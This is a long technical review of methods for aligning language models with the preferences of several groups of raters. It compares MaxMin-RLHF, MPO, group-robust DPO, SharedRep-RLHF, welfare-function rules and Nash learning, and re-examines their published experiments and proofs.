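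The pooled result also has a simple explanation. If each group chose at random between reviews that differed only in the quality it did not care about, a positive review would beat an equally long negative one 90 percent of the time, and a short review would beat an equally positive long one 60 percent of the time. The pooled reward model would then score the positive review 2.20 points above the negative one, but the short review only 0.41 points above the long one. That preference for short reviews would be too weak to have much effect on training. Giving the minority's comparisons more weight would strengthen it without maximin.

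Wang and colleagues repeated the task with a larger model, Llama 3.2-3B, and evaluated it on 400 prompts. Pooling again satisfied only one of the two preferences, but this time it neglected sentiment instead of length. The MPO policy balanced the two, with a weight of 0.386 on sentiment and the rest on brevity. This supports the earlier finding that pooling can neglect a compatible preference, although which preference it neglects depends on the data and the training. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, also reran the GPT-2 test and found that maximin brought the minority near parity only when it made up at least about 20 percent of the data.

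### The experiments with opposed groups

The main experiments used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and groups with opposite tastes. GPT-4 simulated all the raters, 40 per group, with 30 for training and 10 for testing. In the first dataset, one group wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. In the second, one group wanted concise answers and the other wanted very informative ones. In the third, one group wanted friendly, humorous answers and the other wanted unfriendly ones.

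The researchers first measured how pooling affected the reward model when they changed the ratio of the groups in the first dataset:

| Majority : minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage happens between 1:1 and 2:1. At 10:1, the reward model predicts the minority's preferences less accurately than chance, so training on it would tend to push the policy away from what the minority wants. Accuracy for the majority rises by only about 5 percentage points, while accuracy for the minority falls by 28. A developer who measured accuracy on raters in the same 10:1 ratio would miss the problem, because the result would be 69 percent, the same as with the balanced data.

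The accuracy at 1:1 also suggests that the groups disagreed less than their instructions imply. When the two groups prefer different responses in a pair, a single ranking can match only one of them. If both groups judged the same pairs, accuracies of 66.8 and 70.4 percent are therefore possible only if they agreed on at least 37 percent of the pairs. Perhaps some responses were better than others for any reader.

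The clustering algorithm then received 60 training raters, half from each group, and had assigned all of them correctly by the fourth round. The researchers trained a maximin policy on the two resulting reward models and compared it with policies trained on pooled data. GPT-4 judged each policy's answers against those of the original Tulu2-7B, using each group's preference in turn. A win rate above 50 percent means the group prefers the trained model. The group listed first in each pair was the majority in the 10:1 data.

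| What the simulated group prefers | Maximin | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple answers | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Expert-level answers | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Concise answers | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Informative answers | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Friendly answers | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly answers | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Compared with pooling at 10:1, maximin raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points and the majority's slightly. All three minorities had win rates below 50 percent under 10:1 pooling, so by this measure preference training had made the model worse for them than no preference training.

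### How much of the gain comes from rebalancing

The comparison with 10:1 pooling does not isolate the effect of the maximin rule, because the maximin policy's reward models also came from evenly balanced data. A developer whose raters were split 10:1 would have far less data for the minority's reward model, and Chakraborty and colleagues did not test maximin under those conditions. Comparing maximin with 1:1 pooling is fairer because both used the same balance of raters.

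Compared with 1:1 pooling, maximin's advantage for the three minorities shrinks to 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points, and the average advantage falls from about 12 points to about 4. Balancing the data therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of the original gain overall, and four fifths for the concise and informative groups.

The clustering step is still useful because a developer cannot balance the groups without knowing who belongs to which, and the algorithm can supply that information when the data contain no group labels. The developer could then weight the groups equally and train one pooled reward model without maximin. That would be simpler, since the training loop would not have to compare scores between groups.

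The remaining 4 points may not reflect a real difference. The researchers tested every policy on the same 50 prompts. If GPT-4 judged each prompt once, the standard error of a win rate is about 7 points, and the standard error of a difference between two policies could be as large as 10. Some of the published percentages, such as 51.97, cannot come from 50 single judgments, so the researchers probably repeated some judgments. Repetition averages out the judge's inconsistency but not the luck of which 50 prompts were chosen. In the results for expert-level answers, the minority's win rate fell from 52.0 to 44.0 percent, rose to 48.0, and then fell to 45.1 as its share of the pooled data shrank, which suggests how large the noise is.

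Maximin beat 1:1 pooling for all six groups, which is some evidence of a real advantage. Two separate reward models, each fitted to raters who agree with one another, may give a clearer training signal than one model fitted to contradictory choices. But the six results are not independent, because each pair comes from the same two policies and all six share the same prompts. A repeat with several hundred prompts and several training runs would show whether the advantage is real.

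### What simulated raters leave out

GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the win rates measure how well a policy satisfies GPT-4's interpretation of a one-sentence instruction. The 30 training raters in a group were also nearly identical, since they all had the same instruction. This makes the clustering look easier than it would be with people, because the same person may want simple answers about tax and expert answers about their own field.

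*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) fine-tuned models on ratings from real people in different demographic groups and found substantial variation within the groups. A maximin policy represents each group by its average preferences. If a group is divided, raising its score may not help the members who differ most from the rest, so the worst-off people may not belong to the worst-off group.

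A later clustering experiment, in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), also used simulated raters. It sorted 60 of them into groups and fitted a separate reward model to each group, but did not use a maximin objective. With 20 prompts, the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose for every group, by 27.6 and 32.8 points for the two minorities and by 7.3 for the majority, without any rule for combining the models. These figures imply that the majority went from best-served to worst-served, at about 63.5 percent accuracy.

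### Later tests of the maximin objective

Wang and colleagues tested maximin on three objectives instead of groups of raters: being helpful, harmless and humorous. They started from Qwen 2.5-7B and compared MaxMin-RLHF with MPO and with Reward Soups, which combines separately trained models with equal weights. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the results against the original model. A maximin method should do best on whichever objective has the lowest win rate:

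| Penalty weight β | Reward Soups (equal weights) | MaxMin-RLHF | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.8% | 44.6% | 46.3% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 46.1% | 53.1% |

MaxMin-RLHF did no better than equal weights in the first case and worse in the second, although it was trained to raise the lowest score. MPO pursues the same kind of objective and came first both times, so the problem may be MaxMin-RLHF's training loop rather than maximin itself. The difference could also come from the quality of the reward models, because MaxMin-RLHF used three publicly available ones, while MPO used policies that the researchers had trained on comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

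With β at 0.1, the weight that MPO learned for humour fell almost to zero, because the policy trained to be harmless already scored well on humour. The maximin objective gives no credit for further improvement for a group that is not the worst off, however easy that improvement would be.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) also tried taking the minimum, as one of five ways to combine three reward functions, and presented sample responses from each. The samples can show that taking the minimum changes what a model writes, but not whether it helps the worst-off group.

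Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) ran the test closest to real human disagreement, in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. They used the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, which record how people in many countries answered 2,554 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology, and treated each country as a group. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, to predict how a typical group would answer. For each country, a small network trained on its answers scored the model's predictions. The researchers then combined the countries' scores by taking the minimum, the average or the maximum.

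Training on the minimum instead of the average made little difference. In one version of the task, the model ranked four answers by popularity, and its score depended on how many it put in the right place, with more credit for the top places. The worst-served country scored 0.44 after training on the minimum and 0.47 after training on the average. Training on the minimum also lowered the average score across countries, from 0.58 to 0.53. In another version, the model estimated the share of people who chose each answer, and the reward was based on how far its estimates were from the true shares. The worst-served country's result was then the same to two decimal places under both rules.

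Part of the reason may be that the countries' answers were too similar for the rule to matter. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that groups may agree more in these data than they usually would. They also took the minimum separately for each question, so a different country could determine the reward each time. MaxMin-RLHF would instead average each country's scores over all questions and help the country with the lowest average. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about that method, and a difference of 0.03 may be noise.

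The Pew answers come from real people, but they are opinions about the world, not judgments of a chatbot's responses. None of these experiments trained a maximin policy on comparisons from groups of real raters and then tested whether members of each group preferred the result. Such a test would need to include a pooled policy with equal group weights, because that alternative came closest to maximin in Chakraborty and colleagues' results.

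## What happens when groups are labelled in advance, small or noisy?

Developers who already know each rater's group can skip clustering and train directly for whichever group the model currently fits worst. This can help a group that ordinary training neglects. But a group can look badly fitted only because its raters are inconsistent or disagree with each other. Measuring each group against the best result achievable for that group largely solves this problem. A small group may also supply too few comparisons to train its own reward model. Sharing part of the reward model across groups has helped in some experiments and hurt in others.

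### Training on the worst group's loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapt DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons. They calculate the average DPO loss for each group and look for the policy that minimises the largest of these losses.

Taking the largest loss is equivalent to choosing group weights, which add up to 1, so that the weighted sum of the losses is as large as possible. Training therefore adjusts the weights and the policy in turn, and each step has three parts:

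1. The algorithm draws one comparison at random from the whole dataset.
2. It multiplies the weight of that rater's group by e^(step size × loss × N/n), where N is the total number of comparisons and n is the group's own number. It then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.
3. It updates the policy on that comparison, in proportion to the group's new weight times N/n.

The factor N/n compensates for small groups. A group with a tenth of the data comes up in one step out of ten, but each of its comparisons counts ten times as much.

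Repeated multiplication shifts weight toward the group with the higher loss. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.7 and 0.4, and each round multiplies a group's weight by e^(0.5 × loss). The weights are 0.54 and 0.46 after one round, and 0.82 and 0.18 after ten. In real training, the extra weight should reduce the first group's loss, so the weights would shift more slowly.

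Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that this objective can damage average performance, so they also offer a blend:

(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × largest loss

With five groups and χ = 0.5, every group keeps a weight of at least 0.1, and the worst-fitted group gets at most 0.6. The paper leaves open how a developer should choose χ.

The paper abbreviates its method to GRPO, but in most writing about language models, GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm. The "group" in that algorithm is a batch of responses to the same prompt, not a set of people.

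### What changes when the policy knows the group

Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name to the prompt, so the policy is partly personalised. It can answer each group differently and has less need to compromise between them, whereas MaxMin-RLHF trains one policy to behave the same way for everyone. In the student-aid example, a policy that knew a user came from a low-income family could mention the Pell Grant to that user and leave it out for others, so there would be no conflict to resolve with mean welfare or maximin.

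One of the paper's proofs supports this reading. When the prompt names the group, the policy that solves the ordinary training problem also solves the worst-group version, because it can do its best for each group separately. The worst-group objective therefore makes a difference only if something stops the policy from fitting every group, such as too little data, too little training or too small a model. In that case it affects which groups benefit most from the limited training, but it doesn't settle whose values should prevail.

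Relying on labels has its own drawbacks, because the deployed system must know or guess each user's group and it treats everyone in that group alike.

### Results on simulated choices and opinion surveys

The first tests used simulated choices by two groups, with 300 comparisons and 20 repetitions. They compared the worst-group method with, among other methods, ordinary training that weighted each comparison to offset the difference in group size. When the groups differed only in size, at 20 to 80, the worst-group method did little better than this reweighting, and in one case did exactly as well. It had a clear advantage when one group's preferences were also harder to learn.

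In some of the simulations, one version of the method reduced the highest loss among the groups but chose worse responses for the worst-served group than ordinary training did. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

For a test with real opinions, the researchers used answers to survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 examples per country. Each prompt asked for the opinion of people in a named country and listed the possible answers. They treated the country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a random alternative as the rejected one. They trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO. IPO's squared loss pushes the preferred response ahead by a fixed amount instead of widening the gap indefinitely.

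Over five runs, the worst-group version had lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO for the worst-fitted country, and a smaller gap between countries. It gave more weight to the two countries the model had predicted worst before preference training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, which had two of the three largest datasets, so a shortage of data was probably not the cause.

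The experiment has three main limitations:

- It did not include ordinary training with weights for group size, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from rebalancing.
- The test sets were a tenth of the data, or only about 31 examples for China and 71 for Japan.
- Using only the most popular answer treats a country that splits 51 to 49 the same as one that splits 95 to 5.

Predicting a group's opinions also differs from serving its members well. A model can correctly predict what most Egyptians think about a political question without having learned what kind of answer Egyptian users would want from a chatbot.

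### When a noisy group looks neglected

The loss measures how badly a model predicts a group's choices, not how badly its responses serve the group. Suppose one group splits 95 to 5 on every pair of responses, and another splits 60 to 40. Even a model that predicts both splits perfectly has an average loss of 0.20 for the first group and 0.67 for the second. Worst-group training therefore keeps favouring the second group, although no further training could reduce that group's loss.

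Carelessness, firm factions or near-indifference could each produce the 60 to 40 split. Completely indifferent raters have nothing at stake, yet their 50 to 50 split gives a loss of 0.69, the highest possible for a perfectly fitted group.

If the prompt names the group and the model has enough capacity, this mostly wastes training effort. It does more harm when both groups must share a single prediction. In this example, both groups prefer response A, and the table shows the prediction each objective produces. Excess loss is a group's loss minus the lowest loss achievable for that group.

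| What training minimises | Predicted chance of choosing A | Excess loss, 95–5 group | Excess loss, 60–40 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, with equal weights | 77.5% | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Largest loss | 60% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Largest excess loss | 79.5% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Minimising the largest loss fits the noisy group exactly and ignores the other group's much firmer preference. With the squared loss from the survey experiment, the ratio between the groups' lowest achievable losses would be about 5 to 1 instead of 3.4 to 1. That experiment largely avoided the problem because its labels recorded only each country's most popular answer, which removed the disagreement within countries.

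### Measuring each group against its own best

Minimising the largest excess loss, as in the last row of the table, is a form of the regret rule from the previous section. Standard worst-group training differs, as *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) points out, because it does not subtract the part of a group's loss that no model could avoid. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) shows another reason to subtract it, besides noise: even two groups from the same population can have different lowest losses if the data record more information about one of them.

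*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) tested a regret method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. When unequal amounts of noise were added to the groups, the method did better than standard worst-group training and about as well as an earlier regret method by Agarwal and Zhang. Without the added noise, it was slightly worse than both at reducing the largest regret. It ran nearly twice as fast as the earlier regret method, which needs extra training runs to estimate each group's lowest loss.

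A group's lowest achievable loss is hard to estimate when the group is small. A flexible model can memorise a few dozen comparisons and reach a very low training loss, which would make the estimate too low. The group would then seem to have a large excess loss and would receive too much weight. Developers would need to estimate the lowest loss on comparisons held out from training, but a small group has few to hold out.

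### Mixing separately trained policies

These three papers concern machine learning in general, but some preference methods also use regret. One is MinMax-DPO, and another is MPO, although Wang and colleagues present MPO as a maximin method. To put the groups' scores on a common scale, MPO subtracts the following amount from each group's scores for a prompt:

β × log(average of e^(score/β) over the reference policy's responses)

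This amount is the highest score that any policy could achieve for that group, after the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Subtracting it leaves the group's shortfall from its own best policy, so raising the lowest normalised score is the same as reducing the largest regret. In the student-aid example, MPO would therefore follow the regret rule rather than maximin.

This makes MPO less vulnerable to noisy groups. The best policy for a group with weak or inconsistent preferences is close to the reference policy, so the group loses little unless the mixed policy moves far from the reference. However, careless answers also make real preferences look weaker, so a minority whose raters were careless would receive less protection.

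To find each group's weight in the mixture, MPO starts with equal weights and repeatedly samples a prompt and several responses from the reference policy. It adjusts the weights by multiplication, much as Ramesh and colleagues do, to minimize the sum of the products in its mixing formula before rescaling. Suppose one group's policy produces response A 88 percent of the time and the other's produces it 12 percent of the time. With equal weights, the product for each of the two responses is √(0.88 × 0.12), or about 0.32, and the total is 0.65. The negative logarithm of this total is 0.43, the gap both groups had under maximin in the earlier table.

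The policies do not change during this search, so MPO learns only one number per group. However, the finished system takes a lot of compute to run, because every policy must process each response. Adding a group means training another policy and finding all the weights again. The formula applies to whole responses, but language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so mixing the policies token by token gives only an approximation.

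Wang and colleagues' test with three objectives also shows that mixing can reduce performance on a single objective. With β at 0.5, a policy trained only to be helpful beat the original model in 56.1 percent of comparisons on helpfulness but only 47.6 percent on harmlessness. MPO scored 54.9 percent on helpfulness, 53.1 on harmlessness and 57.1 on humour, so it was slightly less helpful than that policy but better on the other two objectives. With β at 0.1, helpfulness was MPO's weakest objective and fell below the original model's level.

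The researchers also removed one policy at a time from the mixture. Each time, the score for that policy's objective fell below zero, the original model's average. Removing the helpful policy, for instance, lowered the helpfulness score from 0.05 to −0.11 and raised the other two scores by about 0.1 each. The mixture was therefore trading the objectives off against each other.

### Sharing a layer when a group is small

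MPO and MaxMin-RLHF both learn from each group separately, so a group with little data fares badly. When Mukherjee and colleagues reran the film-review test, this happened to the minority when its share was below about 20 percent. Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the maximin objective but changes the reward models. It adds a layer that learns from all the comparisons and describes each response by a small number of traits. Each group has its own weights for combining these traits into a score. If everyone values correct answers, for example, the model can learn to recognise them from the majority's comparisons, and needs the minority's comparisons only to learn how much that group values them.

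The mathematical case for the method is weaker than the paper suggests. The error bound for each group depends on the total number of comparisons, however few come from that group. The bound cannot hold in general, because it would guarantee accurate weights even for a group that supplied no comparisons. The proof that the method outperforms separate fitting also requires every allowed reward model to give different scores to responses to at least one prompt, but the allowed models include one that scores every response zero.

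The design does not force groups to share anything either. If there are at least as many traits as groups, each group can use a separate trait, which amounts to fitting separate reward models. All the experiments had two groups and at least two traits, so any benefit had to come from how training used the shared layer.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with simulated groups:

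- **Film reviews.** The majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted reviews that were mainly positive but also short.
- **School mathematics problems.** Both groups gave correctness a weight of 20 percent. The majority otherwise wanted brevity, and the minority wanted detailed reasoning in a Socratic style.
- **Chatbot conversations.** The majority cared mostly about harmlessness and somewhat about helpfulness, while the minority cared only about helpfulness.

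The table shows how often the minority's scoring rule rated each method's responses higher than those of a maximin policy trained on the groups' true scores. A rate of 50 percent would mean that learning from comparisons had left the minority no worse off.

| Minority's share of data | Film reviews, separate models | Film reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared layer |
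|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

On film reviews, the shared layer was better every time, by 0.8 to 7.5 percentage points. It also raised the majority's average score. This task suited the method because both groups wanted short reviews.

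The paper's headline gain of up to 20 percent comes from the mathematics task with a 5 percent minority, where the rate rose from 4.9 to 25.3 percent. Part of that gain may be luck, because the separate models did much worse with 5 percent minority data than with 1 percent, which suggests an unusually bad training run. With 15 and 20 percent minorities, the separate models beat the paper's method by 5.6 and 8.9 points, although the paper calls that method dominant. Sharing probably helps when a group has very little data but makes its reward model less accurate once the group has enough data to train its own.

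In the chatbot task, the minority's rate rose by only 1 or 2 points. The shared layer made the result worse by the maximin standard, because the majority had the lowest average score and scored lower with the shared layer than with separate models. With a 1 percent minority, the majority's score was −0.33 with the shared layer and −0.12 with separate models. With a 10 percent minority, the scores were −0.24 and −0.22.

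### Does the worst-off group have the weakest preferences?

Mukherjee and colleagues also present a lemma that would link maximin to the problem of noisy groups. According to the lemma, the group with the lowest average score under the maximin policy is the one whose own best policy has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability most evenly over the possible responses. A group with strong preferences has a low-entropy best policy, concentrated on a few responses. If the lemma were true, maximin would always train for the group with the weakest preferences, as measured by entropy.

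The lemma is false as stated. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores does not change its choices, best policy or entropy, but it can stop that group from having the lowest score. The error arises because the proof drops a term that differs between groups. In the version they published at the AAAI conference, Mukherjee and colleagues point out that comparisons do not determine such constants, and they make groups comparable by assuming that scores are linear in known features.

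The lemma fails even under that assumption. Suppose scores depend only on length, and the two candidate responses are 100 and 200 words long. One group strongly dislikes length and scores them −5 and −10, while another barely minds and scores them −0.1 and −0.2. If β is 1 and both responses are equally likely at the start, the first group's best policy produces the shorter response 99 percent of the time, and the second group's does so about 52 percent of the time. The first group's best policy has much lower entropy, yet that group has the lower score under any policy. The paper's estimate of how much data maximin needs relies on the lemma, so it is also unsupported.

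The situation the lemma describes can occur. If one group scores two responses at 2 and −2 and another scores them at 0.1 and −0.1, both prefer the first response. A policy that usually produces that response still leaves the second group with the lower score, because that group had little to gain. Maximin would then train the policy for the second group, even though its members hardly care which response they get.

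### Groups that do badly without being small

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* describes two of its three groups as under-served minorities, but each group had 20 simulated raters. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed answers, and one technical, formal answers. The study therefore shows what can happen when groups of equal size have conflicting tastes, but it does not test what happens to a group with fewer raters.

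The pooled reward model predicted only 46.9 percent of choices correctly, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Conflicting preferences probably left it with little to learn, and it also had more inputs (768) than training comparisons (about 730). Separate reward models raised accuracy to 67.9 percent, even though the clustering only partly recovered the true groups. However, they had information that the pooled model lacked, because choosing the right reward model for a test rater requires some information about that rater's group.

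The gain in overall accuracy is too large to be chance, but the evidence that separate models treated the groups more equally is weak. The test set had only about 80 comparisons per group, so each group's accuracy has a standard error of roughly 5 percentage points. The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell by 6.3 points, which could easily be chance.

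## What other rules are there besides the average and the worst case?

Mean welfare and maximin are the two ends of a continuous family of rules, with Nash welfare in between. Every rule in this family requires a measure of how good each response is for each group, while other rules require only comparisons between responses. Nash learning, the best known of these other rules, has a stronger guarantee for mean welfare than standard training but gives minorities little protection.

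### One formula from the average to the worst case

Economists call the rules in this family power means. If the groups have shares w₁, w₂ and so on, and a response gives them utilities u₁, u₂ and so on, then

welfare = (w₁ × u₁^p + w₂ × u₂^p + …)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives mean welfare. The formula approaches Nash welfare as p approaches 0, and it approaches the lowest utility, the quantity that maximin maximizes, as p goes to minus infinity. The table shows the formula's results for the earlier example, in which 60 percent of raters value responses A to D at 10, 9, 7 and 5, and 40 percent value them at 0, 2, 4 and 5.

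| Response | p = 1 (mean) | p = 0.5 | p near 0 (Nash) | p = −1 | p = −5 | p → −∞ (maximin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | **6.2** | 5.6 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2 |
| C | 5.8 | **5.7** | **5.6** | **5.4** | 4.7 | 4 |
| D | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | **5.0** | **5** |

The choice moves from B to C when p drops below about 0.6, and from C to D when p drops below about −3. A developer who wanted a compromise between the average and the worst case would therefore choose C for a wide range of values of p.

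The number p sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone who is badly off. If one person has half the utility of another, a small gain for the worse-off person counts 2^(1−p) times as much as the same gain for the better-off one. The two gains count equally at p = 1, while the worse-off person's gain counts twice as much under Nash welfare (p = 0) and 16 times as much at p = −3. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) note in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that every rule with p below 1 satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, which means that moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises welfare, provided the transfer is smaller than the gap between them.

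Maximin can end in a tie. Suppose a fifth response, E, is worth 8 to the majority and 5 to the minority. Its lowest utility is 5, the same as D's, so maximin ranks them equally even though E is better for the majority and no worse for anyone. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off group, so it picks E. But exact ties are rare among scores from a trained reward model, so leximin would seldom change the result unless the developer treated nearly equal scores as tied.

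A developer can also maximise mean welfare while keeping everyone at or above a set floor. In the four-response example, a floor of 2 selects B, a floor of 3 selects C and a floor of 5 selects D. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares floors with three other rules on Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot responses: maximising mean welfare, standard pooled training, and random dictatorship, which draws one rater at random and follows that rater's preferences. Under all three, welfare varied widely between people and some people were harmed. The floor prevented this but lowered mean welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. In two other datasets, on allocating kidneys and donated food, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in how strong those preferences were.

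### Learning a separate reward for each party

To use any of these rules, a developer first has to estimate utilities from comparisons. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study how to do this when each comparison is labelled with the party that made it. A party can be one person or a group. In their example, one party values three responses, K, L and M, at 1, 0.5 and 0, and an equally large party values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so a reward model trained on them cannot distinguish the responses and may favour K or M, each of which is worthless to half the population. If the developer instead learns a separate reward for each party, Nash welfare and maximin both select L.

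The method has three steps:

1. It fits a reward for each party. All the rewards draw on a small set of shared traits, much as in SharedRep-RLHF.
2. It works out which other rewards would also be plausible for each party, given the comparisons.
3. It rates each policy by the lowest Nash welfare that any of these plausible rewards would give it, and picks the policy with the highest rating.

Caution in the last step helps avoid choosing policies that look good only because few comparisons have tested them. Nash welfare also needs positive utilities, but comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Zhong and colleagues therefore add a fixed constant to every reward, and acknowledge that its size can change which policy wins. In the four-response example, adding 10 to every utility would change the Nash winner from C to B.

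Their main theorem limits how far the chosen policy's welfare can fall short of the best possible. With high probability, the shortfall is at most proportional to

√((r² + d × r² × log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of comparisons per party, M the number of parties, d the number of features, r the number of shared traits and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. The same expression applies to mean welfare, Nash welfare and maximin, so four times as much data halves the limit under any of them. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the choice of welfare function mainly determines the social goal, not how hard the rewards are to learn.

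That conclusion rests on an upper limit, which does not prove that the three rules need equal amounts of data in practice. When parties supply different amounts, n is the smallest of those amounts. The resulting limit suits maximin, because the party with the least data may be the worst off, but it is probably too pessimistic for mean welfare, where an error about one party affects only a small part of the total.

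The researchers also ran a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, in which half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the others. Their method came closer to the best Nash welfare than fitting each party separately did. It also beat two pooled reward models, one of which gave every party equal weight, and more data did not close the gap for either. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, balancing the data accounted for most of maximin's apparent gain. Here balancing was not enough, because no single reward model could represent the three clusters. The policy trained for Nash welfare also achieved higher mean welfare and higher minimum welfare than ordinary pooling. But the researchers built the simulation to satisfy their theorem's assumptions, so we can learn little from it about how often real populations are like this.

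These results cover only policies that always give the same response to a prompt. If a policy can choose among responses at random, the developer must decide whether to average before or after applying the welfare function. A policy that produces K half the time and M half the time gives each party 0.5 on average. The Nash welfare of those averages is 0.5, the same as for L, but every response the policy produces has a Nash welfare of zero.

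Fan and colleagues apply the welfare function to each complete sequence of decisions before averaging, so that a policy does not count as fair merely because its unfair outcomes cancel out. They prove that this makes the problem harder, since no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best Nash welfare in every case unless P equals NP. The policy may also need a memory of past outcomes. For example, an assistant that buys a household's desserts should take into account who got their favourite last week.

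Even the simpler version takes a lot of computation to optimise for a language model. In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) set a target level of welfare and train the policy to get as close to it as possible. If p is minus infinity and the target is near the highest achievable minimum, the result is close to that of MaxMin-RLHF. Their method also lets each group combine several objectives with its own value of p.

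### Choosing a lottery from comparisons alone

A rule without utilities can still use how often raters prefer each response to each of the others. These majority preferences can form a cycle, with most raters preferring red to blue, blue to green and green to red, so that no response is a Condorcet winner. A maximal lottery handles this by assigning probabilities to the responses instead of picking one. If we draw one response from the maximal lottery and one from any other lottery, raters prefer the first at least half the time on average. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Kreweras and its systematic development to Fishburn.

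Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to language models. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts how often raters would choose the first. They then look for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

where π′ is any rival policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium: if two copies of this policy compete, neither could win more often by changing. (Nash learning and Nash welfare are both named after the mathematician John Nash but are otherwise unrelated.) During training, the policy competes against a mixture of its current and original versions, and the preference model's prediction serves as its reward.

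Game theorists also call this objective maximin, but the worst case here is the rival policy that beats π most often, not the outcome for the worst-off group. The preference model has already averaged the raters' choices, so the rule has no information about which raters are losing.

When a Condorcet winner exists, Nash learning without a penalty gives it all the probability. In the four-response example, the trained policy therefore always produces A, the majority's favourite. It would do the same with a majority of 51 percent. If the two groups had equal weight, every pair would split evenly and every lottery would be maximal, so equal weighting would not produce a compromise either.

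Munos and colleagues show the advantage of the maximal lottery with an example of three responses and three types of rater. Type 1 always prefers response 2 to response 1, type 2 always prefers response 1 to response 3, and type 3 always prefers response 3 to response 2. Each type chooses at random between the responses in the other two pairs. If the types are equally common, the majority preferences form a cycle, and the maximal lottery picks each response with probability one third.

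If type 1 shrinks to 30 percent of raters and the other types grow to 35 percent each, the lottery shifts slightly, to 35 percent each for responses 1 and 2 and 30 percent for response 3. A pooled reward model would rank response 1 narrowly first, so a policy trained on it without a penalty would produce only response 1. With a penalty, with β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy would produce response 1 about 45 percent of the time, much closer to the lottery's 35 percent.

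Munos and colleagues argue that the lottery better reflects the diversity of preferences, but its probabilities do not match each type's share of raters. Type 3 makes up 35 percent of raters, but the lottery picks the response they favour 30 percent of the time. Type 1 makes up 30 percent, and the lottery picks their response 35 percent of the time.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects to both methods mainly because they lack this proportionality. If two responses split raters 51 to 49, both methods give the leader all the probability when there is no penalty, and a small change in opinion reverses the outcome. Under maximal lotteries, a response can also lose probability by gaining support. In the example with equally common types, suppose response 3 starts to win five sixths of its comparisons with response 2 instead of two thirds. Response 3's probability falls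 from 33 to 25 percent, because weakening response 2 helps response 1, which beats response 3.

Random dictatorship is exactly proportional if it produces the favourite response of whichever rater it draws. But proportionality can leave some raters worse off without helping the others. In the four-response example, random dictatorship would produce A 60 percent of the time and D 40 percent of the time, worth 8 on average to the majority and 2 to the minority. Always producing B would give the majority 9 and the minority the same 2. Pooled comparisons do not show each rater's favourite, so Kim and colleagues work out what share of raters could favour each response. For example, a response that wins only 30 percent of its comparisons with some rival can be the favourite of at most 30 percent of raters. Their method uses these limits to guarantee each response a probability of at least some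 fraction of its supporters' share.

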